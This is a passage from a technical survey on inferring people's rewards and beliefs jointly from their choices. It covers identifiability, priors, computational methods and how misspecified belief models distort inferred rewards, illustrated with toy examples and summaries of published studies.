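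But the analyst must know the dynamics that the person plans with. Suppose the person switches to a weaker pill that is equally burdensome to take, and believes that it raises the chance of waking well by half as much. They now take it on 52% of evenings (log-odds of 0.1). If the analyst knows that p was 0.7 for the original pill, the two log-odds determine that c = 0.8 and w = 10. If the analyst does not know p, they can still find c = 0.8, but learn only that (p − 0.5)·w = 2. This again fits both w = 10 with p = 0.7 and w = 5 with p = 0.9. It also fits a person who wants to be ill (w = −10) and believes that the pill harms them (p = 0.3), much like the reversed pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

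Even the estimate of c depends on using the same parameter for both pills, just as the braking example depended on the driver having the same belief about the brakes at both speeds.

### A second kind of trip to the café

The first café example has one observable number, p·u = 2, and two unknowns. An analyst who assumes that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can bound the reward u. Dividing 2 by each limit puts u between 3.33 and 5.

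That may be all a helper needs. If A is really open on 40% of mornings, a trip there is worth between 1.33 and 2, so the friend should recommend it over B whatever the value of u. If A is open on only 25% of mornings, the trip is worth between 0.83 and 1.25, and the right advice depends on u.

To fix u exactly, the analyst needs a situation in which p and u combine differently. Suppose that on some mornings a closed café costs the person a known 1, because the wasted walk makes them miss a bus. On those mornings

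log-odds of choosing A = p·u − (1 − p) − 1

Since p·u is 2, the right-hand side simplifies to p. If the person goes to A on 62% of these mornings, the log-odds are 0.5, so p = 0.5 and u = 4. The two equations identify p and u unless p is zero, because otherwise neither row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the other. The rows are (u, p) for ordinary mornings and (u + 1, p) for bus mornings.

The person's tastes and beliefs are now identified, but a precise estimate takes many observations. The analyst gets p by subtracting one log-odds from the other, and each has its own sampling error. To reduce the standard error of p to 0.1, the analyst would need about 930 mornings of each kind. If the penalty for missing the bus were 5 instead of 1, about 47 of each would be enough, because the person's belief would have a much larger effect on their choices. Cao and colleagues similarly note that when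 two environments give nearly redundant equations, small errors in the estimated policy can lead to large errors in the reward.

The method also depends on the person having the same p on both kinds of morning. They have more at stake on bus mornings, so they might check the opening hours first. Suppose u is 4 and p is 0.5 on ordinary mornings but 0.55 on bus mornings. The log-odds on bus mornings are then 0.75, so the analyst concludes that p = 0.75 and u = 2.67. A change of 0.05 in belief causes an error five times as large in the estimate of p.

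Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, uses the same idea to prove a general result. The analyst sees a person choose from many sets of options and also sees what happened afterwards. If the options vary enough, the analyst can identify the person's beliefs separately from their tastes, even if both vary at random, and can tell whether the beliefs are correct.

Duraj's main example is an employer who hires candidates from one group more often than from another, although candidates from both groups succeed half the time. The employer may wrongly expect the second group to do worse, or may simply prefer the first. We can't tell which from hiring rates alone. But suppose the employer is offered a refund worth 1 whenever a new employee fails. If the employer is soft-optimal, the log-odds of hiring a candidate rise by the employer's believed chance that the candidate will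 fail. If they rise by 0.5 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, the employer wrongly believes that candidates from the second group fail 70% of the time, whatever the employer's preferences between the groups.

Duraj assumes that what the person privately knows does not depend on the options they face. An employer who took the refund as a hint that the candidates were weak would violate this assumption, as would the café-goer who checks the hours only when a bus is at stake.

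### What a prior is worth

An analyst can put a prior on p instead of setting hard limits on it. One way to judge how much the prior contributes is to estimate the amount of separating data that would be equally informative.

Imagine a probe that works as follows. The analyst draws a number between 0 and 1 at random and offers the person a choice. They can have a lottery ticket that wins a prize with that probability, or they can win the same prize if café A turns out to be open. Someone who cares enough about the prize to choose without noise will bet on the café whenever the number is below p. This happens with probability p, however much they like the coffee. After n probes, the share of bets on the café estimates p with a standard error of

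√(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 0.5, the standard error reaches 0.1 when n is 25. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore carries about as much information as 25 probes, or about 930 mornings of each kind in the bus example. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 is equivalent to 100 probes, so an analyst who uses one is claiming to know as much as someone who has run that many.

The comparison holds only if the prior is centred correctly. Suppose the analyst's prior is centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the person's p is actually 0.3. The prior is off by 0.2, which is the typical error from about five probes. The analyst can correct this error with real probes. If the prior counts as 25 probes, the combined estimate is 0.4 after 25 real probes and 0.34 after 100.

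The analyst's best guess for p stays at 0.5 however many ordinary mornings they observe. Those mornings show only that p·u is 2, and if the analyst places no limits on u, any value of p is compatible with that. The analyst therefore concludes that u is 4 when it is really 6.67.

Observing more people does not help either. If an analyst uses the same prior for a thousand café-goers whose average p is 0.3, the average estimate is still 0.5. Probing each person once would give their average belief to within about 0.015. The probes' errors are independent, so they average out, but an error in a shared prior shifts every estimate in the same direction.

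### Parallel results in economics

Economists reached a similar negative result before computer scientists did. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) treat the Bellman equations as conditions that observed choice frequencies must satisfy, and work out how much of the model those conditions leave undetermined. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), they found that an analyst who observes only choices cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs without restricting preferences.

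The problem remains when people have an extra bias towards the present, described by the factor β. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that once the analyst fixes β and the ordinary discount factor, one set of utilities fits the choices. Identifying the discount parameters requires a further assumption, and the paper uses exclusion restrictions on utility.

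Economists often deal with the remaining freedom by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* warns that this convention can cause errors when choices have later consequences. It cites work by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki on firms that enter and leave a market. Researchers cannot separate the cost of entering, the cost of operating and the value recovered on leaving using firms' choices alone, so they usually set one of the three to zero. This does not affect predictions about a subsidy of known size, but it can bias predictions about what firms would do if the transition probabilities changed, and can even give them the wrong sign. Correcting someone's false belief changes the transition probabilities they plan with, so an analyst who wants to predict the effect of the correction should not rely on a payoff arbitrarily set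 to zero.

Some economists have gone further and identified the false beliefs themselves. Aguirregabiria and Magesan's study of McDonald's and Burger King, discussed in the first section, uses an exclusion restriction: each firm is assumed to have some characteristic that affects its own profits but not its rival's. If Burger King responds to such a characteristic of McDonald's, the characteristic must change what Burger King expects McDonald's to do.

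In a simplified version, let B(z) be the probability Burger King assigns to McDonald's opening a store when McDonald's has characteristic z. Opening its own store is worth α + δ·B(z) to Burger King, where α is its profit without the competitor and δ is the effect of competition. Suppose the analyst knows that B is 0.2 at one value of z and 0.7 at another, and infers from Burger King's choices that opening is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Then δ = −2 and α = 1.4. At a third value of z, where opening is worth 0.6, B must be 0.4. If McDonald's actually opens a store 70% of the time there, Burger King underestimates the chance of competition.

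The restriction also lets the analyst test whether beliefs are correct without knowing any of them in advance. If they are correct, the value of opening must fall in a straight line as McDonald's true chance of opening rises, which the analyst can check with three or more values of z. To measure the beliefs, the analyst also needs reliable estimates of B at two points. These might come from a survey, or the analyst might have reason to think that the firm judges those cases correctly. The two estimates and an assumption about profits then replace a full set of separating data.

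*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2021) shows that an analyst can recover both a person's preferences and their beliefs about how the world changes from choices alone. When decisions end at a known date, the paper's main assumption is that payoffs and beliefs stay the same over time, so any change in behaviour must come from the approaching end.

The pill example shows why this helps. Suppose being well is worth a known 10 and the person's decisions end after one final evening. The pill cannot do any good that evening because no day follows, so the log-odds of taking it are −c. If the person takes it 31% of the time, c is 0.8. On the evening before, when they still have a day ahead of them, they take it 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1.8 higher than on the final evening, and this difference must equal 0.9·(p − 0.5)·10, so p is 0.7.

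The assumption of stable payoffs is strong. An and colleagues apply their method to women's working lives with data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. If people come to enjoy work less as they approach retirement, the analyst could mistake this change in taste for a belief about what work will bring. Cao and colleagues similarly rely on stability. They show that an analyst who knows the dynamics can often recover a constant reward from how a person's choices change over time, provided the task has a fixed end and the final reward is known.

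When decisions have no end date, An and colleagues assume that the person correctly understands how one of the variables changes. The analyst then knows what the person expects from that variable, so the person's response to it shows how much they care about the future. The analyst can compare their responses to other variables with their response to this one. The analyst still has to decide which variable people understand. A person's own age is a safe choice but may not vary enough to be useful, while prices vary a great deal but people often misjudge them.

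In the model of costly attention from the first section, choices can reveal even a false prior. The more recent *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* shows that this also works when people differ from each other, if the analyst observes everything that makes them differ and the observed conditions vary enough. It fails if people also differ in ways that the analyst cannot see. Likewise, in the café example, the 73% and the 62% identify one person's p and u, but if they are averages over a crowd, many different mixtures of tastes and beliefs could produce them.

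The paper restores the result by assuming that people's prior is not too different from the truth. This is also a belief family, defined by distance from the truth. The assumption suits people with some experience of the choice, but it excludes the large mistakes that a helper would most want to find.

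## Fitting beliefs and rewards together

An analyst who has chosen a belief family and a reward restriction can estimate the beliefs and the reward from the same behaviour. Let θ stand for the reward parameters and φ for the belief parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions for given θ and φ. It is the product of π(a | s; θ, φ) over all the choices in the record. The outcomes of those actions depend on the real dynamics and not on θ or φ, so the analyst can leave them out.
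2. Choose a prior for θ and a prior for φ.
3. For each candidate pair, solve the person's planning problem, using the internal dynamics M that φ describes. This gives the action probabilities that the likelihood needs.
4. Multiply the likelihood by the priors and rescale the results so that they sum to one. This is the joint posterior.
5. For each θ, add up the joint posterior over every φ. This gives the probability of each reward with the beliefs averaged out.

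In the café example there is no future to plan for, so the calculation fits in a small table. Suppose the analyst allows three values of p and three of u, considers all nine pairs equally likely in advance, and sees the person go to café A on seven mornings out of ten. The joint posterior is then

| | u = 2 | u = 4 | u = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.25 | 3% | 11% | 24% |
| p = 0.5 | 11% | 24% | 1% |
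| p = 1 | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| Beliefs averaged out | 38% | 36% | 25% |

The analyst should report the bottom row. The average value of u is 4.2, so a friend who knows that A is open on 40% of mornings would expect a trip there to be worth 1.7, and should recommend it over café B. The friend would also know there is a 38% chance that u is 2, in which case B is better.

### What a single best fit hides

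Many methods report only the pair with the highest posterior probability. In the table, the three explanations from the first section tie, so which one a program returns will depend on rounding error or where its search began. The friend's advice would then depend on the same arbitrary details.

With continuous parameters, these equally good explanations form a ridge, a line along which a change in belief compensates for a change in reward. More observations of the same kind narrow the ridge but don't shorten it.

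Averaging over beliefs also favours rewards that fit the data under a wider range of beliefs. Suppose every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance, and the data restrict p·u to between 1.6 and 2.4. Then u = 4 fits for any p from 0.4 to 0.6, while u = 8 fits only for p from 0.2 to 0.3. Under a uniform prior on u, 4 is about twice as probable as 8, although their best fits are equally good. Evans and colleagues' model penalised temptation in the restaurant study for the same reason.

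Ridges also appear in models of movement. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) considers people who stop short of a target, either because they believe targets are usually close or because they dislike overshooting. In simulated data, the posterior contained the true values, but the estimated belief and cost of overshooting were correlated, so the data did not clearly separate them. The paper attributes this to the model of behaviour rather than to its approximate computations, which matched an exact solution in a related case.

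An analyst whose software finds only the best fit can still look for a ridge by fixing u at several values, refitting p each time and comparing the fits. If the fit barely changes, the behaviour contains little information about u.

### Three ways to do the computation

Solving the planning problem for every candidate takes the most computation. The simplest approach is the grid that Evans and colleagues used. It produces the whole posterior, including any ridges, but quickly becomes slow as parameters are added. With seven parameters, ten values of each and a tenth of a second per planning problem, a single computer would need nearly 12 days.

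A coarse grid can also miss good explanations. Suppose the analyst has 10,000 mornings of data, with 73% of trips to A, and uses steps of 0.1 for p and 1 for u. The data determine p·u to within a few hundredths of 2. The grid contains p = 0.5 with u = 4, which fits, but its closest value for u = 3 is p = 0.7, where p·u is 2.1. The analyst would reject u = 3 almost completely, although u = 3 fits perfectly with p = 0.667.

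Gradient methods begin with one candidate and repeatedly adjust all the parameters in the direction that improves the fit. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, derive that direction for a soft-optimal chooser:

∂ log π(a | s)/∂φ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂φ − Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂φ

A change in belief makes an action more likely if it raises the value of that action by more than it raises the average value of the actions available. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives the effect on Q:

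∂Q(s, a)/∂φ = γ Σₛ′ (∂M(s′ | s, a)/∂φ) V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ M(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂φ

The first term is the effect of expecting different outcomes from this action. The second carries back the effects on later choices. The analyst can solve these linear equations directly, which takes about (|S||A|)³ operations per parameter, or guess the derivatives and update them repeatedly, which takes about (|S||A|)² per round. With 100 states and 5 actions, that is 125 million operations against 250,000, so updating takes less computation if it needs fewer than 500 rounds. Herman and colleagues prove that the updates converge, and they reduce the number of rounds by starting from the derivatives found for the previous parameters.

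Gradient methods can handle many more parameters than a grid, but they may stop at a local maximum. On a ridge, the answer depends on the starting point. In the café example with 73% of trips to A, a search that climbs in small steps from p = 0.5 and u = 2 ends near p = 0.93 and u = 2.1. Starting from p = 0.1 and u = 6, it ends near p = 0.33 and u = 6. Running the search from many starting points reveals this dependence but requires more planning. Reddy and colleagues' penalty on the soft Bellman error avoids solving the planning problem at every step, but it does not remove the ridge.

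The third approach, in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, trains one network for the whole family before the analyst looks at any data. The network is trained with a newly drawn set of beliefs and rewards in every episode, and the analyst can then reuse it for every person in a study. With more simulated trials, the likelihood became smoother and its peak moved closer to the agent's true parameters.

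Training takes a long time, and the analyst has to choose the range of parameters in advance. The network also only approximates the best plan. If its plan is poor for some combination of beliefs and rewards, the analyst may reject the right explanation or mistake the network's errors for the person's.

For two or three parameters, a grid is usually best because it shows the whole posterior. With more parameters, the analyst can use gradients to guide random sampling from the posterior, which still gives a range of explanations instead of one.

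### Learning the mistakes instead of assuming them

A looser family is less likely to exclude the person's real mistakes, but it leaves more explanations to choose between. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how loose the family can be. They represented the person's whole way of planning with a neural network that takes a map and a reward as inputs and predicts what the person will do.

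Shah and colleagues still needed two assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This lets the network learn from many tasks, but the reversed pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still fits the person's behavior. They therefore need the second assumption, which is that either the person is close to optimal or the analyst knows the rewards in some of the tasks.

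If the analyst knows the rewards for some tasks, they train the network on those tasks, then hold it fixed and search for the rewards that explain behaviour in the others. If no rewards are known, they train the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour, assuming that the answer lies near this starting point.

The experiments used random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated people included an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and a myopic planner who looked only a short way ahead. Two others were overconfident or underconfident that each move would have its most likely outcome. Each of the six appeared with and without soft-optimal noise, making twelve in all. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations from the person, and its score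 was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner obtained by pursuing the inferred reward:

| How the network modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be soft-optimal | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with rewards known in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, with neither of these aids | 2.6% |

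Learning the person's way of planning scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the better of the two fixed assumptions. The benefit was largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. For the naive discounter, the score rose from 77% under the soft-optimal assumption to 98% when learning used known rewards. For people without noise, assuming they were optimal worked about as well as learning.

The version in the last row predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 62% for the version with known rewards. It had found a planner and a reward that were each wrong but together predicted behaviour well. Good predictions, even in new mazes, are therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

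Shah and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to the network, which only approximates planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the score for the optimal person rose from 87% to 98%. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the bias, and recommend a middle ground between learning biases flexibly and building in known human biases.

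That comparison covers only the optimal person. Across all twelve people, the exact planner averaged 72%, less than either learned version. It averaged about 96% for the six people without noise but only 48% for the six with noise. Exact planning is therefore an advantage only if the model of the person is roughly right. Combining an exact planner with a belief family that has a few parameters is one version of the recommended middle ground, although Shah and colleagues did not test it.

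Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop the model of planning altogether. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The method came close to the highest possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. In simulated robotics tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were.

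The method assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. It can therefore replace a belief family only when the analyst already has a large collection of behaviour with known rewards, which is a form of separating data. For real people, those rewards are usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

### Priors that favour correct beliefs

Another way to limit a loose family is to allow any belief but treat those far from the truth as unlikely. Herman and colleagues use the strongest version of this idea in their experiments, where they assume that the person's beliefs and the real dynamics are the same. Their general method has separate parameters for the reward, the beliefs and the real dynamics, which the analyst may not know either.

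The person's choices then help the analyst learn how the world works. Herman and colleagues simulated a traveller crossing terrain taken from a satellite image. Moves worked as intended 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in forest. If the traveller takes long detours around the forest, the analyst can infer that it is hard to cross, even if few recorded trips go through it.

The method fitted 45 parameters for the dynamics as well as the reward. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two methods that estimated the dynamics from observed movements alone, and it predicted behaviour better on a second satellite image. The simulated traveller had no false beliefs, so these results show the value of joint estimation only when the person's beliefs are correct. If the analyst gives the beliefs their own parameters, observed movements provide information only about the real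 dynamics. The choices then have to determine both the beliefs and the reward, and the ridge can return.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the analyst set how accurate the person's beliefs are likely to be. Their prior is

P(φ) ∝ exp(λ Σ log M(s′ | s, a))

where the sum runs over the recorded outcomes. A belief is more probable in advance if it would have predicted those outcomes well. With λ = 0 the prior has no effect, and as λ grows it concentrates on the beliefs that best match the record.

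Suppose the record contains 100 trips to café A, which was open on 40 of them. With λ = 0.1, the prior counts as ten trips and puts p at roughly 0.28 to 0.55, one standard deviation either side of its mean. If the person's behaviour implies that p·u is 2, u is between 3.6 and 7.1. With λ = 1, that range narrows to between 4.4 and 5.7. But with a flat prior on u, the best fit is p = 0.4 and u = 5 for every λ above zero, because only the prior on p distinguishes the points on the ridge. An analyst who reported only the best fit would therefore give the same answer whether they were nearly certain that the person was well informed or very unsure of it.

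Wei and colleagues report a single best fit, though they note that standard approximations could provide the full posterior. They explain that without the prior, the fitting procedure can account for an observed action either by raising its reward or by assuming the person is too optimistic about where it leads. They say the prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent".

They demonstrated this with a simulated expert walking to one corner of a 5-by-5 grid. The fitted reward is a set of weights that sum to one, and the goal's true weight is 1. With λ = 0.001, the goal received a weight of 0.21, and the fitted expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With λ = 0.5 and λ = 10, the goal's weight rose to 0.43 and 0.41, and impossible moves became less common in the fitted beliefs.

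In simulated robotics tasks, Wei and colleagues fitted a reward and a policy to ten expert demonstrations, using a separate set of recorded movements to learn the dynamics. Their two algorithms outperformed existing methods in six of nine tests. The tests measured how well the learned policies performed and did not check whether the method had recovered a person's beliefs. Wei and colleagues leave finding suitable priors for biased people to future work.

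When people's beliefs are badly wrong, a prior centred on the truth causes a milder form of the error caused by assuming rational expectations. If a café-goer really has p = 0.25 and u = 8, the best fit above still gives u = 5.

### When people rate behaviour instead of acting

False beliefs also affect how people judge a machine's behaviour. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer a reward from people's ratings of a robot when those people may misunderstand how the robot works. In the model, each person imagines what a good robot would do, given that person's own reward and beliefs, and rates the actual robot by how probable its moves are under that imagined policy.

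Gong and Zhang use a Gaussian prior for the weights of the reward features and a Dirichlet prior for the beliefs. A Dirichlet prior is a distribution over sets of probabilities, here the chances of each outcome of each action. Its form does not require the beliefs to resemble the real dynamics, so it can allow larger mistakes than Wei and colleagues' prior. To make the computation manageable, Gong and Zhang approximate the posterior by treating the reward and the beliefs as independent. This approximation gives a spread for each but cannot show a ridge, because on a ridge each reward goes with a particular belief.

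In a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid, one corner was desirable and another was undesirable. The simulated people believed either that the robot's up and down controls were reversed or that all four controls were rotated. The table shows the distance between the inferred and true rewards, where smaller is better:

| Method | Up and down reversed | All controls rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.2 | 12.6 |
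| Adapted version of Herman and colleagues' method | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Standard method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.3 | 28.0 |

When up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite of the true preferences. Both methods that estimated beliefs avoided this error.

Gong and Zhang then asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. Carrying an umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a wheeled one, and each group gave 12 usable sets of answers. People expected the humanoid to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had set it to spill less. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). The method recovered both differences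 from the ratings, while the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite preference.

This evidence from real people is encouraging but limited. The comparison checks only the direction of two differences between small groups, and it uses answers to one question about getting wet as a proxy for people's true preferences. Gong and Zhang also acknowledge that the solution is not unique and that their choice of distributions helps select one.

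A later experiment tested this work's premise that changing what people believe changes the feedback they give. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help an elf plan routes to a cookie on a map with cliffs. The researchers gave everyone the same goal but told them, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the results.

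People gave feedback by comparing two routes, correcting a route and placing obstacles to interrupt one. The instruction changed how likely people thought the elf was to slip, which in turn shifted their feedback by about 0.6 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy and 0.3 on maps that looked icy. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so an analyst cannot expect to avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

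The instruction also affected feedback in ways that the measured belief did not explain. On the icy maps, this remaining effect was about twice as large as the effect through belief. The single question about the chance of slipping may have measured people's beliefs imperfectly, or people may have treated the instruction as a hint about which routes to prefer. In the second case, a model with one parameter for the chance of slipping would attribute part of the change in feedback to the reward, even though the goal had not changed.

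Participants in that experiment had no chance to learn while they gave feedback, but people usually do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including those of Reddy and colleagues and of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's policy stays fixed, and it studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. Suppose a café-goer with u = 4 believes during the first half of the record that p is 0.75 and during the second half that it is 0.25. They go to A on 88% of mornings in the first half and 50% in the second. An analyst who knows u but fits one belief to the whole record would infer a belief that p is 0.45, which the person never held. Letting φ change over time would avoid this error, but it adds parameters and requires an assumption about how people learn.

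## How a wrong belief family distorts the inferred rewards

A belief family is misspecified if it does not contain the beliefs that produced the behaviour. For example, an analyst has a misspecified family if they fit one fixed belief to a café-goer who is still learning, or assume that people misjudge the speed of a game when in fact they react too slowly. Few families will be exactly right, so an analyst needs to know how much a given error in the beliefs distorts the inferred reward. Published results seem to conflict. Some prove that an arbitrarily small error in the beliefs can make the inferred reward worthless, while others find that the two errors shrink together.

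### What a misspecified fit converges to

With unlimited data, fitting by maximum likelihood is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts:

D = Σₛ w(s) Σₐ π*(a | s) log [π*(a | s) / π(a | s; θ, φ)]

Here π* is the person's actual policy, π is the policy the model predicts for reward parameters θ and belief parameters φ, and w(s) is the share of time the person spends in state s. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are right in every state the person visits, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm.

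If no parameters in the family bring D to 0, the fit converges to the ones that minimize D, which statisticians call pseudo-true. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes them as the actual target of a misspecified fit and warns that this is dangerous if the analyst wanted to know something else.

Suppose a café-goer believes that café A is open with probability 0.25 and values it at 8. On ordinary mornings they go there 73% of the time. On bus mornings, when finding A closed reduces their reward by an extra 1, they go 56% of the time. The analyst's model assumes the person is certain A is open, so it predicts the same percentage on both kinds of morning. With equal numbers of each, the best fit is the average, 65%, which corresponds to u = 1.6. If nine mornings in ten are bus mornings, the inferred u falls to 1.3. The person's tastes are the same in both records, but the estimate from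 a misspecified model depends on which situations the analyst observed.

More data make the wrong answer look more certain. The true value of u is 8, but after 100 evenly split mornings the analyst would report 1.6, give or take 0.2. After 10,000, the estimate would still be 1.6, with a margin of only 0.02.

An analyst who computes a full posterior has the same problem. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), in 1966 Berk became the first to study how a posterior behaves when the model is wrong. He found that it concentrates on the set of parameters that minimise the divergence. If several parameters tie, as they do on a ridge, the posterior need not converge to any one of them.

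*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains why, using a learner who considers only two possibilities, both false. Each observation changes the log odds between them, on average by the difference between their divergences from the truth, so even a small difference adds up. Suppose the analyst sees only ordinary mornings and considers two values, u = 1.5 and u = 3, both with p = 1. These predict 62% and 88% of trips to A, and the real figure is 73%. Each morning favours u = 1.5 by 0.056 nats on average, so after 100 mornings the typical odds are about 275 to 1. The analyst is then almost sure that u is 1.5, which is less than a fifth of the true value.

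The divergence compares predictions, so the parameters that minimize it need not include the reward closest to the true one. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) adds that these pseudo-true parameters may not be meaningful when the data contain outliers, because the divergence is very sensitive to outliers. The penalty is 6.9 nats for an action the model gives a probability of 0.1%, compared with 0.3 nats for an action at 73%. A few choices made for reasons outside the model can therefore greatly change the inferred reward.

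Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, examine whether the pseudo-true value is still the best available guide when an analyst knows the model is wrong, for a class of linear estimation problems. They find priors under which a rational decision-maker's beliefs concentrate on that value, but small changes to those priors overturn the result. They also derive confidence intervals that cover the true parameter at the stated average rate however wrong the model is. Soft-optimal planning is not linear in beliefs and rewards, so an analyst cannot simply apply those intervals here.

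### No error in the beliefs is small enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. The person turns rewards into a policy with planner g, but the analyst assumes planner f. If the true reward is R*, the analyst sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). f is robust to the error, up to a tolerance ε, if every such R is within ε of R*.

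The result depends on how one measures distance. The ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards does not work well. Multiplying every reward by ten moves the list a long way without changing what the person prefers. Reversing the sign of very small rewards hardly moves the list but turns every preference around. Skalse and Abate therefore use the 0-to-1 distance from the section on identification, which is called STARC and takes three steps to compute:

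1. Among all the rewards that potential shaping and redistribution can produce from R, find the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, unless that is zero.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

As before, a distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a reward guessed at random would usually be about 0.5 from the true one.

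By this measure, some errors do no harm. The soft-optimal model tolerates any error in the assumed noise level, because a noisier person behaves exactly like one whose rewards are all scaled down. More generally, the model tolerates a mistake if and only if the person behaves like a soft-optimal chooser with a nearby reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such people, for instance someone slightly mistaken about a task's objective. It finds that the learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the demonstrator's own reward does, apart from the usual estimation error.

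Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst's discount factor differs from the person's by any amount, the model is not robust for any tolerance below 0.5. This holds in every environment where at least one choice of action affects what happens next. They prove the same for errors in the dynamics, even if the analyst is wrong about only a single action in a single state. This second result holds whether one compares the rewards under the person's dynamics, the analyst's or some third set. The theorems cover both optimal and soft-optimal planners, and they place no restriction on the rewards.

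The second theorem therefore applies to any belief family that misses the person's internal dynamics M, however narrowly.

### How a tiny error does so much damage

The proofs use pairs of rewards that are equivalent under one belief but not under another. Suppose a person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or take a detour that gives a reward of a immediately and a reward of b one step later. Their discount factor is 0.91, so the detour is worth a + 0.91b. It is worth 1 both to a person with a = 1 and b = 0 and to a person with a = −909 and b = 1000, and both take it 73% of the time.

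Suppose the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and infers that a = 1 and b = 0, which fits the behaviour perfectly. If the person has the other reward and the helper plans with 0.9, the helper recommends the detour even though it is worth −909 + 900 = −9 to the person. Planning with the person's own 0.91 can also go wrong, because the reward a = 901 and b = −1000 fits the behaviour under the assumed 0.9 too, but makes the detour worth −9 at 0.91.

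The dynamics theorem works the same way, with redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose the person believes café A is open 51% of the time, but the analyst thinks they believe it is open 50% of the time. If the person values A at 100 when it is open and −100 when it is closed, a trip is worth 51 − 49 = 2 to them, and they go on 73% of mornings. The analyst might conclude that the trip is worth 2 whether A is open or closed. If A is in fact open half the time, the trip is worth 0 on average under the true reward, so the friend should recommend café B but will recommend A.

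Skalse and Abate give a less contrived-looking example on a grid, where an analyst and a person disagree about whether the ground is slippery. On slippery ground, a step to the right goes right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time, and steps in the other directions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for any movement that is at least partly rightward and −1 for any that is at least partly leftward. Another gives −1 for moving straight right, 2 for either rightward diagonal, and the opposite amounts for moving left. On slippery ground, both average 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down, so a person who believes the ground is slippery behaves the same way under either. On firm ground, where nobody moves diagonally, going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second.

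The reversals in the detour and café examples required very large rewards. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor, applied to a later reward of 1000, changes the value of the detour by 10. If the analyst knew that no later reward exceeded 10 in size, the same error could change that value by at most 0.1. The helper could still give the wrong advice to a person who was almost indifferent, but that person would lose at most 0.1 in value by following it. A STARC distance does not reflect this limit, because it does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

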